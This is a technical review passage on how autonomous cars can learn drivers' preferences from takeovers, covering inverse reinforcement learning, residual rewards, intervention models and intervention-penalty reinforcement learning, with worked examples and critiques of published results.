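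The update as printed would miss this because it uses only the latest comparison. It would produce the weights (0.45, 0.89), which give the trajectory from the first takeover a score of 0.89 and the expert's alternative 0.67, so the car would learn to repeat its first mistake. Maximizing the margin over both comparisons gives (0.95, 0.32), which is consistent with both takeovers. Hu and colleagues' system does retain some earlier information, since the zone is based on all the earlier data and the old reward helps to shape the next expert trajectory. Storing all the comparisons and using them in each update would still be safer.

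The car could also keep the whole range of explanations. Kim, Park and Han (2026) do this for lane keeping in *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, using manual driving by two people in a simulator. Their controller has a preferred position in the lane, which depends on the curvature of the road, and a look-ahead distance, which sets how sharply it steers back to that position. Different combinations of the two can produce similar paths, so the researchers calculate how probable each combination is. Unlike a single best fit, these probabilities show how much uncertainty remains. The two drivers' preferred paths and look-ahead distances differed by more than that uncertainty, so their driving styles probably do differ.

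In the lane-change example, if every direction that fits the first takeover is equally likely, the average direction is again (0.6, −0.8), and the planner chooses B. But under 43% of the directions, it would choose A. A controller that took this into account could keep its factory behaviour until another takeover made the choice clearer. Kim and colleagues use averages to set their final controller, which discards most of this information.

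### Simulated drivers with fixed tastes

Hu and colleagues tested their system in MATLAB on a straight choice between two lanes, along 200 metres of road. The car changed lanes when slower traffic held it up, and a simulated driver took over whenever the car's behaviour departed from what that driver expected. The researchers varied three things:

- The car drove at 45 mph with traffic at 40 or 35 mph, or at 65 mph with traffic at 60 or 55 mph.
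- The headway of the vehicles in the neighbouring lane was 50, 45, 40, 35 or 30 metres.
- The aggressive driver expected a time gap of 1.15 seconds and a lane change lasting 1.7 seconds, the neutral driver 1.23 and 2.1 seconds, and the cautious driver 1.76 and 2.5 seconds.

The system needed an average of 13.8 updates (range 6 to 26) before a simulated driver stopped taking over. Each update took 0.08 seconds, so computing time should not be an obstacle to learning during a drive. To measure progress, the researchers divided the distance the car covered before the takeover by the length of the lane change. A takeover after 30 metres of a 50-metre lane change scores 0.6, and a lane change without a takeover scores 1. The score eventually reached 1 for every simulated driver.

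The system learned fastest with aggressive drivers. Hu and colleagues explain that these drivers take over more often, which narrows the zone sooner. That would reduce the number of lane changes needed, but not obviously the number of takeovers, and the paper gives 13.8 for both. Hu and colleagues also conclude that crowded traffic made learning faster, but they report the opposite in their results section, where they explain that tight spaces force the car into a conservative style far from what the driver expects.

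The system learned 24% more efficiently when it started a new case with experience from earlier ones, which Hu and colleagues present as evidence that experience accumulates. But if the average of 13.8 updates is for a system with no prior experience, an experienced one would still need 10 or 11 in each new kind of traffic. A controller that had learned the driver's general preferences should need far fewer. The gain may be modest partly because the system uses separate weights for every step.

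The claim that the system learns 13 times faster than conventional ones is weaker. It rests on a 2021 paper by Yang, Zheng, Wang and El Kamel, whose method Hu and colleagues did not run in their own simulation. The conventional systems learn from ordinary driving data, which drivers produce without extra effort. A takeover happens because the car has just done something unwelcome, so 14 takeovers could annoy a driver more than 180 recorded lane changes.

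The simulated drivers are also unlike real ones. The aggressive and neutral types differ by only 0.08 seconds in time gap, or 2.3 metres at 65 mph. All three types, even the cautious one, prefer very quick lane changes, unless Hu and colleagues count only the middle part of the manoeuvre as its duration. On the smoothest path across a 3.5-metre lane, a change in 2.5 seconds requires a peak sideways acceleration of 3.2 m/s², and one in 1.7 seconds requires 7.0 m/s², which is near the grip limit of ordinary tyres.

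Each simulated driver follows a fixed rule, whereas real commuters are less consistent and often take over for reasons unrelated to driving style. The simulation shows that the loop can converge when every takeover expresses the same stable preference, but not how it behaves with real drivers.

### A hard limit and a soft preference

If a system put everything it learned into the reward and did without a zone, the planner could trade a boundary violation for gains on other features. If every metre beyond the boundary lowered the reward by two points, a trajectory that gained three points elsewhere could go 1.4 metres too far and still be chosen. A hard limit would exclude that trajectory regardless of what it gained elsewhere.

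Learned weights can also err in a dangerous direction. In one of Abbeel and Ng's styles, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, driving straight into them. The learned reward gave collisions a small positive weight, although the demonstrator was indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng guarantee nothing about individual weights, and the resulting policy copied the style, but a car that relied on such a weight to avoid collisions would be unsafe.

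*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025), a later work from the same group at Tongji University, generalises the separation. It places comfort in the cost function and risk tolerance in the constraints, which lesson learning can refine during driving. This division is sensible because a driver in a hurry may accept harder steering to save time, but will still take over if the car gets too close to a lorry.

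Kim and colleagues use a softer form of limit. They discard demonstrations that break fixed safety limits, then make controller settings less probable if the simulated car comes closer to the edge of the lane than a warning distance c₀. With c for the smallest clearance, each simulated drive below that distance adds

((c₀ − c) / c₀)²

to a safety cost, which is 0 at the warning distance and 1 when the car touches the edge. The penalty increased the smallest clearance with little loss of fit to the driver's paths, and more so where the demonstrations left the clearance uncertain. It works well for choosing settings before a drive. During the drive it forbids nothing, so a car would still need a firm limit.

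In the lane-change system, the separation is incomplete. The reward includes the distances to the two other cars, so it also covers safety. The expert trajectory comes only from the old reward and the zone, so the driver's actions influence the new weights only through the estimate of the zone. The correction can therefore move the car away from the edge of the zone, but it can't learn a preference that the zone doesn't capture.

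Any error in the estimated zone carries over to the reward. Suppose a driver accepts 0.8 to 4.2 metres at some step, but mislabelled samples produce an estimate of 0.2 to 3.0. The centre is then at 1.6 metres instead of 2.5. With an old preference for 1.5 metres and q = 1, the expert drives at 1.55 metres instead of 2.0, so the car hardly moves although the driver wanted it further over. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't help, because it covers only how closely the learner matches its expert's performance, and here the expert is the system's own guess.

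Later takeovers can correct the zone, but the reward changes only when the driver takes over. Once the zone is good enough that the driver stops taking over, the weights stop changing, even if they still favour a path the driver merely tolerates.

Real demonstrations would provide independent evidence. *Personalized Lane Change Planning and Control by Imitation Learning from Drivers* describes a controller that adjusts its cost function, and its model of the car and driver, until its lane changes match a few recorded ones. The researchers tested it in a driving simulator and on a real vehicle. Learning from recorded lane changes removes the need for a constructed expert, but brings back the problem that people may not want the car to drive as they do.

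A simpler check would use the recording of the takeover. Even if the driver's path is too late and too abrupt to copy, it usually shows which way the driver wanted to go. If the driver moves the car to the left of its planned path and the constructed expert path lies to the right, the software should discard the update.

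## Learning only the difference from the factory reward

As a side effect, Hu and colleagues' update gives a weight of zero to any feature that has the same value in the driven and the constructed trajectory. If the steering is equally hard in both, it no longer affects the new reward, even though the driver never objected to it.

A delivered controller already drives acceptably, so most of its reward needs no correction. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, therefore keep the existing policy and learn only a residual reward, the part of the person's reward that the factory reward lacks:

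driver's reward = factory reward + residual reward

MEReQ (maximum-entropy residual-Q inverse reinforcement learning) combines a method for inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour with one for adapting a policy to an added reward.

### Better trajectories are more likely

Real drivers don't always choose the trajectory they like best. The usual model of this is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses a trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

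P(trajectory) = exp(R) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A trajectory that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores three points more is 20 times as likely. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones. The size of the weights now matters as well as their ratios, because larger weights describe a more consistent driver.

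Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived this model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to fill a gap in apprenticeship learning. Many different mixtures of behaviour can match an expert's average features, and apprenticeship learning has no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the features. When the outcomes of actions aren't random, this mixture has exactly the Boltzmann form.

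To find the weights, the software compares two averages for each feature:

change in weight ∝ observed average − average predicted by the current weights

It repeats this until the averages agree. The method also assigns a probability to each route or manoeuvre as a whole. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first street, maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A model that treats every junction as a separate choice gives the two routes that share a street a quarter each and the other a half.

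Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned weights for 22 road features from about 1,850 trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others. On average, the predictions matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still recommends the method for cases where no single reward explains the behaviour clearly better than the others.

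Takeovers give a car much less data to learn from than 1,850 complete trips. They are short and happen in a narrow range of situations, so they contain little information about most of the reward. The plain method still has to estimate the whole reward from them, including how bad a collision is. It can start from the factory policy, but the first update replaces that policy with one based entirely on the inferred reward.

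### A driver who also cares about the gap

In an invented example, the factory reward is 5 × speed + 2 × lane position, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver's reward is the factory reward plus 2 × gap to the car ahead. The learning software has access only to how often the factory policy chooses each trajectory, not to either formula.

When the car comes up behind slower traffic, it has three options, all of which keep it in the centre of the lane. The weight θ in the table is the software's current estimate of how much the gap matters.

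| Trajectory | Speed | Lane position | Gap | Factory policy (θ = 0) | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close up | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 57% | 42% | 27% |
| Ease off | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 35% | 42% | 45% |
| Drop back | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8% | 16% | 27% |
| **Average gap** | | | | **0.25** | **0.37** | **0.50** |

Suppose the gap averages 0.5 while the driver is in control. The factory policy's average gap is only 0.25, so the software raises θ. The predicted average is still too low at θ = 1 and matches the driver's at θ = 2. To get each new column, the software multiplies the factory probabilities by exp(θ × gap) and rescales them to add up to 100%, without using the factory weights 5 and 2.

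The plain method would also have to learn the weights for speed and lane position. All three trajectories have the same lane position, so its observed and predicted averages are always equal, and its weight stays at zero if it starts there. The learned reward would then not favour staying in the centre of the lane. Learning only the residual keeps the factory preference for the centre, even though the takeovers contain no information about it.

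### Changing a policy without knowing its reward

Multiplying probabilities is enough for a single choice, but over a whole drive the software must also account for how each action affects the car's later options. MEReQ does this with residual Q-learning. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for adding a known requirement to an existing policy.

The method starts from Q(s, a), the total future reward the car can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. A higher Q is better here, unlike in Expert Intervention Learning. If the factory policy π chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, then

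α · log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − α · log Z(s)

The temperature α sets how random the choices are. Since Z(s) is the same for every action in a situation, we can use the policy's probabilities to work out how much better one action is than another without knowing the reward.

The residual value Q_R is the difference between Q for the combined reward and Q for the factory reward. Each of these follows a Bellman equation, which breaks a long-term value into the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. When the software subtracts one equation from the other, the factory reward cancels, and so does Z:

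Q_R(s, a) = r_R(s, a) + γ · E[ α̂ · log Σ exp( (Q_R(s′, a′) + α · log π(a′ | s′)) / α̂ ) ]

Here r_R is the residual reward, s′ is the next situation, and the sum covers all actions a′ available there. E is the average over what might happen next, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α̂ is the temperature of the new policy. The new policy then follows

π̂(a | s) ∝ exp( (Q_R(s, a) + α · log π(a | s)) / α̂ )

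If both temperatures are 1, this is the factory probability multiplied by exp(Q_R), as in the table.

Suppose one action takes the car to the three-way choice in the table and another takes it into a queue where every option has a gap of 0. With θ = 2, the choice in the table has a residual value of 0.74 and the queue has 0. With γ = 0.9, the first action gains 0.67 in Q_R, which roughly doubles its probability relative to the second, so the car begins to avoid the queue one step before the gap becomes short.

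Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-lane motorway. They started with a policy that used all the lanes freely and added a reward for keeping right. The car's average position rose from 0.46 to 0.97, where 0 is the left lane and 1 is the right. The share of successful drives stayed at 97.2%, and the original reward fell from 44.7 to 42.2, about the same as for a policy trained on both rewards together. When they started from a policy that had only imitated another driver, the adapted car kept right even more strictly, but its share of successful drives fell from 96% to 93%. They point out that the old policy has to give good guidance in the situations the new one gets into, which the old policy may rarely have encountered.

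They also tried a simpler combination that values the future as if the car would follow only the added reward from then on, and it did much worse in a parking task. A racing experiment shows the same weakness more clearly. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop GT Sophy, an AI driver for the game *Gran Turismo Sport*, from cutting across the grass. When their planner optimised only for staying on the track, it couldn't complete a lap. When they added the logarithm of GT Sophy's action probabilities to the score, time steps off the track fell from GT Sophy's 93 per lap to 9, while the lap time rose from 117.8 to 123.3 seconds.

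Residual Q-learning requires a factory policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Many production cars instead use a conventional planner that always returns its single best trajectory, so every alternative has a probability of zero, and no residual can raise it. But the manufacturer usually knows the planner's reward, because its engineers wrote it, so they can add the residual to that reward and have the planner optimize the sum. Residual Q-learning is more useful for neural networks trained on recorded driving, which have no written reward.

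### Undisturbed driving as evidence

MEReQ also learns from stretches without a takeover. Like Spencer and colleagues, Chen and colleagues divide each stretch into a good-enough part and a bad part just before the takeover. They add the good-enough part to the expert's data as if the expert had driven it. This assumes more than Spencer and colleagues do, since a driver may tolerate driving they would not have chosen.

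Chen and colleagues treat a fixed fraction at the end of each stretch as bad. If the fraction is 10%, the last minute of a ten-minute stretch counts as bad, but only the last second of a ten-second stretch does. A fixed number of seconds would make more sense, because a driver's reaction time doesn't grow with the time since the last takeover.

The undisturbed stretches matter because of a shortcut in how the method compares averages. Chen and colleagues compare the driver's behaviour with an average over whole drives by the current policy in a simulator. The comparison should be with what the car would have done from the same starting point.

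This can give a preference about gaps the wrong sign. Suppose the factory car keeps a 42-metre gap 90% of the time and a 15-metre gap in dense traffic, the other 10%. The driver takes over only in dense traffic and keeps 25 metres there. The software compares the driver's 25 metres with the car's overall average of 39.3 and infers that the driver wants to follow more closely. If it includes the undisturbed driving, the expert's average becomes 40.3 metres, and the residual has the right sign. Starting each simulated drive at the moment of a takeover would fix the problem more directly.

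### A motorway lane and a wine bottle

Chen and colleagues tested MEReQ on two tasks, using both simulated experts and human control for each. In the first, a car drives on a simulated three-lane motorway and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The factory reward is 0.4 for high speed and −0.5 for a collision, and the expert's reward adds 0.5 for the right lane. In the second, a robot arm pushes a wine bottle to a target. The original policy pushes at any height, while the expert wants it to push near the base so that the bottle doesn't tip over.

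The simulated expert on the motorway is a policy trained on the full reward. It takes over when the probability it would have given the car's chosen action is below about 20% for two steps in a row. It hands back control when that probability is above about 22% for four steps in a row.

The researchers measured the takeover rate as the share of time steps when the expert was in control. They counted how many steps of expert driving each method needed before this rate fell to 15%, 10% or 5%. The simulated results are averages over eight runs. The figures come from the 2024 version of the work, which preceded the conference paper by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025).

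| Method | Motorway, 10% | Motorway, 5% | Bottle, 10% | Bottle, 5% | Motorway, human, 5% | Real arm, human, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEReQ | 1,201 | 2,252 | 2,213 | 2,342 | 654 | 423 |
| MEReQ without undisturbed stretches | 1,043 | 1,990 | 2,621 | 3,338 | – | – |
| Maximum entropy, starting from the factory policy | 1,612 | 4,330 | 2,636 | 2,976 | 1,270 | 564 |
| Maximum entropy, starting from a random policy | 2,871 | 4,363 | 4,536 | 5,298 | 2,482 | 879 |

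To reach a 5% takeover rate on the motorway, MEReQ needed about half as much expert driving as the plain method. In the simulated bottle task, it needed about a fifth less. Among the simulated results in the table, its lead over the plain method with a factory start clearly exceeds the uncertainty only on the motorway at 5%. The factory start helped the plain method little at the 5% level. In the bottle task, the plain method's takeover rate with the factory start rose to that of the random start after a single update.

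Using undisturbed stretches saved almost 1,000 samples in the bottle task at 5%, but none on the motorway. It also kept the takeover rate steadier once it was low, when each of the few remaining takeovers has a large effect on the next update.

Chen and colleagues also compared MEReQ with HG-DAgger and with intervention weighted regression, which imitates the expert and gives extra weight to the takeovers. They report that MEReQ needed fewer samples on average than either, though they give no exact figures, and that its results varied less between runs. For the simulated bottle task, they scored the finished policies by the expert's reward. The expert averaged −116, MEReQ −141 and HG-DAgger −158. MEReQ without the undisturbed stretches scored −185, so in this task learning the residual alone did not beat imitation.

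The tests with human control are encouraging but provide little evidence about personal preference. The paper describes "a human expert" and three trials per method, and the researchers told the person which behaviour to enforce. In the motorway test, the screen even displayed the residual reward of the current situation, which the software was supposed to infer. The 654 steps of human control equal more than 16 complete drives of 40 steps each. MEReQ also has to retrain in a simulator between rounds, which delays the next round.

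### Features, side effects and noise

MEReQ can only learn preferences about features on its list. Chen and colleagues build the residual from the features whose weights differ between the expert's reward and the factory reward. On the motorway, only the right-lane feature's weight differs, so MEReQ apparently had to learn one weight while the plain method had to learn three. This probably explains part of MEReQ's advantage, but a car on the road wouldn't know in advance which feature a driver cares about.

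One solution is to put every available feature into the residual, start all the weights at zero and penalise large ones. Ziebart and colleagues note that a penalty on absolute weights follows naturally if the observed averages are uncertain. This penalty tends to leave weights at zero unless the data clearly support another value. The car would then need more takeovers, but no one would have to specify beforehand which features the residual needs.

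If the feature the driver cares about is missing from the software's list, the software attributes the takeover to a listed feature that changed along with it. In the example with slower traffic, a longer gap always comes with a lower speed, so a driver who wants to go more slowly would produce much the same takeovers as one who wants a longer gap. With only the gap on its list, the car would learn to keep a longer gap but still drive at the factory speed on an empty road. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar ambiguity with simulated passengers. Harder acceleration also made them more motion-sick, so different combinations of weights could explain nearly the same preferences.

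The second assumption is that the driver wants everything else to stay as it is. That is reasonable for someone who has chosen to use the system and rarely overrides it. But the car's behaviour can change even when a weight doesn't. In the motorway test, the reward for a single step in the right lane is as large as the penalty for a collision, so a strong residual can outweigh the factory reward's safety terms, and the planner still needs its hard limits.

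The assumption about noise is the hardest to defend for takeovers. The Boltzmann model describes a driver whose choices scatter around the good ones, but takeovers are consistently late. If lateness lowers the average gap in the example from 0.5 to 0.4, the software learns a weight of about 1.3 instead of 2. More takeovers reduce the uncertainty around the wrong value without correcting it. Tests with the simulated motorway expert can't reveal this problem, because Chen and colleagues calculated the expert's action probabilities with the same exponential formula that the learning method assumes.

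The choice of human model may matter less when people are in control throughout. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) compares a standard method with one that models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. For 47 people in a motorway task, the rewards inferred by the two methods had an average correlation of 0.86, about the same as between repeated runs of the same method. For one person, the correlation was only 0.54. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that either found what the person wanted.

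### Later work on driving

Several later methods build on the residual Q-learning in MEReQ. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, extend it to another family of training algorithms and test the extension on simulated walking robots. They also show that a common way of fine-tuning a policy, penalising it for moving away from the old one, can amount to maximising the sum of the old and new rewards. Pronovost and colleagues use residual Q-learning but treat each intervention as a penalty, so they need no list of features.

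Other robotics researchers learn a residual action instead of a residual reward, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot that updates its correction after each takeover episode. In a car, a residual action might be to brake slightly harder than the factory controller in a certain situation. This is quicker to learn because the software doesn't have to infer a reward and retrain the policy. But a residual reward for longer gaps can also make the car change lanes earlier, even if the driver has only corrected its braking.

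Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, deal with the ambiguity of corrections by letting the driver speak. In their simulator, people with a gaming steering wheel could pull the car away from a construction site and say "Stay far from the cones!" The basic update, without speech, is

new weights = old weights + Σ · (features of the corrected trajectory − features of the planned one)

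The matrix Σ sets how freely each weight can change. The running total of these changes is in effect a residual reward, although this method requires the starting weights.

Suppose the correction increases the distance to the cones by 0.4 and reduces lane centring by 0.3. If Σ is the same for both features, the car learns to avoid cones and to drive off-centre. In QuickLAP, a language model picks out the features the driver mentioned, and Σ becomes very small for the others. If Σ is 1 for the cones and 0.01 for centring, their weights change by 0.4 and −0.003. The language model also proposes how much to change the weight of each mentioned feature, and the update combines this proposal with the steering correction.

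Abi Nader and colleagues also change the Boltzmann model to include effort, so that a large correction is less likely than a small one with the same benefit. This explains why a driver may stop short of the trajectory they like best. In their tests on the driving simulator and a robot arm, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone. Participants also preferred the behaviour it learned. The driver needs only a moment to say the sentence about the cones, but has to say it while taking over the steering.

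## What the presence and absence of takeovers reveal

MEReQ learns from driving without takeovers as if the driver had chosen it, except for the last stretch before each takeover. Most of a commute passes without a takeover, so this assumption affects far more of the data than the takeovers do. To judge the assumption, we need to know what makes people take over and what may stop them from doing so.

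### When stepping in is worth the effort

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. Someone who expects the arm to hit the jar will probably step in, but they are less likely to if the jar is plastic, because a collision would do less damage. People have to decide before they see the robot's next action, so their decision depends on what they expect it to do.

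MILE (model-based intervention learning) turns this into a formula. In a situation s, the probability that a person intervenes is

P(intervention) = Φ( Q(s, own action) − E[Q(s, machine's action)] − c )

Q is the long-term value of an action, as in residual Q-learning. E is the average over the actions the person expects from the machine. Korkmaz and Bıyık call these expectations the person's mental model. The constant c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability, which is 50% at zero, 84% at one and 98% at two.

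The table applies the formula to two invented drivers. Taking over is little effort for the first (c = 1) and a nuisance for the second (c = 3).

| Advantage of the driver's own action | Takeover probability, c = 1 | Takeover probability, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |

A takeover rate of 16% could come from the first driver, who sees no advantage in driving differently, or from the second, who sees a clear one. The formula depends only on the advantage minus c, so takeover rates alone can't separate a driver's dissatisfaction from their willingness to act. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task rather than estimating it from the person's behaviour.

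Takeovers also depend on the driver's mental model of what the car will do. Suppose the car is about to brake for a queue, but the driver doesn't expect it to and brakes first. This takeover shows that the driver misjudged the car, which would have braked half a second later. A driver who wrongly expects the car to brake waits too long to take over.

The software can't observe Q, but if the driver chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, the software can compare two actions by the logarithms of their probabilities, as residual Q-learning does. If a driver would brake in a certain situation 60% of the time and carry on 10% of the time, braking is worth about 1.8 points (ln 6) more than carrying on. With c = 1, a driver who wants to brake and expects the car to carry on takes over about 79% of the time.

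MILE trains one neural network to represent what the person would do and another to represent what they expect from the machine. It adjusts both until the formula fits the recorded moments with and without interventions. The absence of an intervention mainly indicates that the advantage was probably smaller than c. This interpretation is more cautious than MEReQ's, because the machine's action can still be worse than the person's own.

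To check the model, Korkmaz and Bıyık had ten people supervise a robot arm that was learning to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. They first watched three attempts to learn what the arm could do, and could then take control at any time. They intervened about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds. In a separate test with one person, the arm reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods in the comparison barely improved.

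These tests support the model for people who have just seen what the machine can do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model assumes an accurate mental model of the machine, which a car's new owner doesn't have. Their simulated comparisons are weaker evidence, because the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own formula.

### When progress stalls

MILE's formula uses only the current situation, but people may watch for a while before they act. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned, which gave 24 training runs. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used its values to judge the robot's actions.

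At any single moment, the robot's action was about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. What differed was the recent past. People tended to step in after the value of the situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose a rule based on progress over the last k steps:

P(intervention) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

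V is the value of a situation, δ is the least progress the person accepts, and α is larger than β. On recordings they had set aside, the researchers compared this rule with one that reacts to the robot's current action and with random guessing at the human takeover rate.

| Rule | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
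| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The random rule's score implies that people were intervening at about 84 of every 1,000 moments. The progress rule would flag about 290 of the 1,000, and about 51 of those flags would be correct. It is the best of the three rules, but it still predicts individual interventions poorly.

Teegavarapu and colleagues report that people stepped in when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. This result may also partly reflect the experiment's instructions, because the researchers first introduced participants to a protocol for intervening, which may have told them to intervene in those cases.

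The progress rule did better at predicting how learning methods would rank with real supervisors. The researchers compared six methods, and simulated supervisors who followed the rule produced exactly the same ranking as four real ones. A method that looks good with the usual simulated supervisor may therefore do worse with real people, which matters here because so many results on learning from takeovers come from simulated drivers.

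Progress is easy to define for a robot arm with a goal. Lack of progress can also explain why a driver presses the accelerator after a minute behind a slow lorry. It is a weaker explanation when the driver takes over because the car is following too closely, since the car is still making progress. In either case, the driver may be reacting to the last half-minute of driving, so software that attributes the takeover only to the car's last action will often be wrong.

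The participants' corrections were also much less reliable than one might expect. Estimated with the reference policy's values, the actions people took while in control would need an average of 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal. Participants chose a better action than the robot's in only 52–70% of their corrections, depending on the person.

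### Trust, attention and tolerance

Drivers also differ in how much they trust the car. *Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles* describes a simulator experiment in which a fully automated car drove through four types of junction in an aggressive, moderate or conservative style. The researchers measured trust moment by moment from how participants pressed the brake and accelerator pedals. The size of the difference between driving styles affected how often people pressed the brake but had little effect on how far they pressed it. If this holds on the road, a controller should learn more from how often a driver brakes than from how hard, because a hard press is not a sign of strong dislike.

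The same pedal press can therefore count as a preference in one study and as a lack of trust in another. Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, found that people trusted a car more when its driving style matched their own, and that trust affected the number of takeovers through their acceptance of the car. A related conference paper, *Investigating the effects of automated driving styles and driver’s driving styles*, sorted 32 people into aggressive and defensive drivers and gave each an aggressive or a defensive car for twelve scenarios. How often they took over depended on the combination of the two styles. These findings support the idea that takeovers contain information about style, although style affects takeovers partly through trust.

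Trust also affects which driving style people prefer. Lee, Dong and colleagues found in *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively* that participants who trusted automated cars more preferred more aggressive styles and tried to take over less often. According to *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (2022), the preferred style depends on both trust and the scenario.

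Trust is therefore a confounder, because it influences both the takeovers and the preference they are used to infer. Suppose a car drives a little more boldly every week and the number of takeovers falls from 20 to 10. The driver may like the new style, or may simply have got used to the car and would now take over less often in the factory style too. Switching between the two styles on randomly chosen days could separate these explanations. Trust probably changes little from one day to the next, so a lasting difference in takeovers would come from the style.

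Neither MILE's formula nor the progress rule accounts for the driver's attention. A driver who watches the road only half the time will miss about half of the moments that would have prompted a takeover. A car with a camera facing the driver could ignore periods without takeovers when the driver was looking elsewhere.

Tolerance is harder to detect because a tolerant driver looks just like a contented one. One of the Porsche commuters grew tired of correcting the car and put up with it, and the recordings would not have shown the change. To see how much this matters in MILE's formula, suppose a driver goes through the same bend ten times without taking over, and each pass is an independent trial.

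| Effort of taking over | Ten quiet passes if the driver is content (advantage 0) | Ten quiet passes if the driver is mildly dissatisfied (advantage 1) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 18% | 0.1% |
| c = 3 | 99% | 79% |

For the driver who takes over readily, ten passes without a takeover are about 180 times as likely if they are content as if they are not, so the absence of takeovers is strong evidence of approval. For the reluctant driver, the ratio is only 1.2, so the car learns almost nothing. The car therefore needs an estimate of how readily a driver takes over before it can learn from the absence of takeovers. A driver who often corrects small things elsewhere on the route probably accepts how the car drives in the places where they don't intervene.

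### A penalty for every takeover

A controller could also learn to avoid takeovers without learning why people take over. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) do this in *RLIF* with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step.

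Luo and colleagues explain the advantage with the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Software that imitates the driver learns to slam on the brakes too, while software that avoids interventions learns to stay out of such situations. Reinforcement learning makes this possible by passing the penalty for a takeover back to earlier actions. If the penalty is −1 and shrinks by a tenth with each step back, an action that leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.35, compared with 0 for an action that leads to no takeover.

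The corrections can then be poor, as long as the person steps in at the right moments. In one simulation, the expert supervising a walking figure's training scored only about 20 on a scale where a good policy scores 100. HG-DAgger, which imitates the expert, reached 12, and RLIF reached 103. When the expert intervened at random moments, RLIF reached only 19, so it was learning from the timing. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg in every test attempt after six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds.

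The simulated experts were poor at the task but good at judging it. They stepped in with 95% probability whenever their own action scored clearly higher than the robot's on a reference value function. RLIF's results got worse when Luo and colleagues used a less accurate value function. Teegavarapu and colleagues' data suggest that this rule describes people poorly. When their four participants supervised RLIF on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 and 12,000 steps. The peg and cloth experiments show that RLIF can work with a real person, but not that it will work with an ordinary driver, whose timing varies with mood and attention.

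### Parked cars and provoked takeovers

If the only reward is a penalty for takeovers, any policy that never causes a takeover is optimal, which may include keeping the car parked.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) describes human-as-AI-mentor deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a person supervises a car in a driving simulator and takes the wheel when necessary. The software learns to value the person's actions above the ones they overrode, and it treats actions the person left alone as acceptable. It is also penalized for each takeover, but it has no hand-written reward for driving well. After 30,000 steps, about a quarter of them driven by the person, the car completed 85% of its test drives.

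Huang and colleagues then changed one part at a time.

| Version | Successful test drives |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85% |
| Same cost for every takeover | 2% |
| No cost for takeovers | 2% |
| Person takes over less often, for longer stretches | 40% |

When every takeover carried the same penalty, the car learned to stay where it started. Huang and colleagues suggest that badly timed takeovers disrupted its learning. A simpler explanation is that a stationary car seldom gets into danger, so standing still was the surest way to avoid the penalty.

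The full method scales the penalty for a takeover by how much the car's action and the person's differ, so the penalty is small when the two nearly agree. It measures the difference with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, here each action's steering and throttle. If the car chooses (0.2, 0.5) and the person chooses (0.1, 0.6), the similarity is 0.98, near the maximum of 1. If both steer straight but the car accelerates and the person brakes, it is −1.

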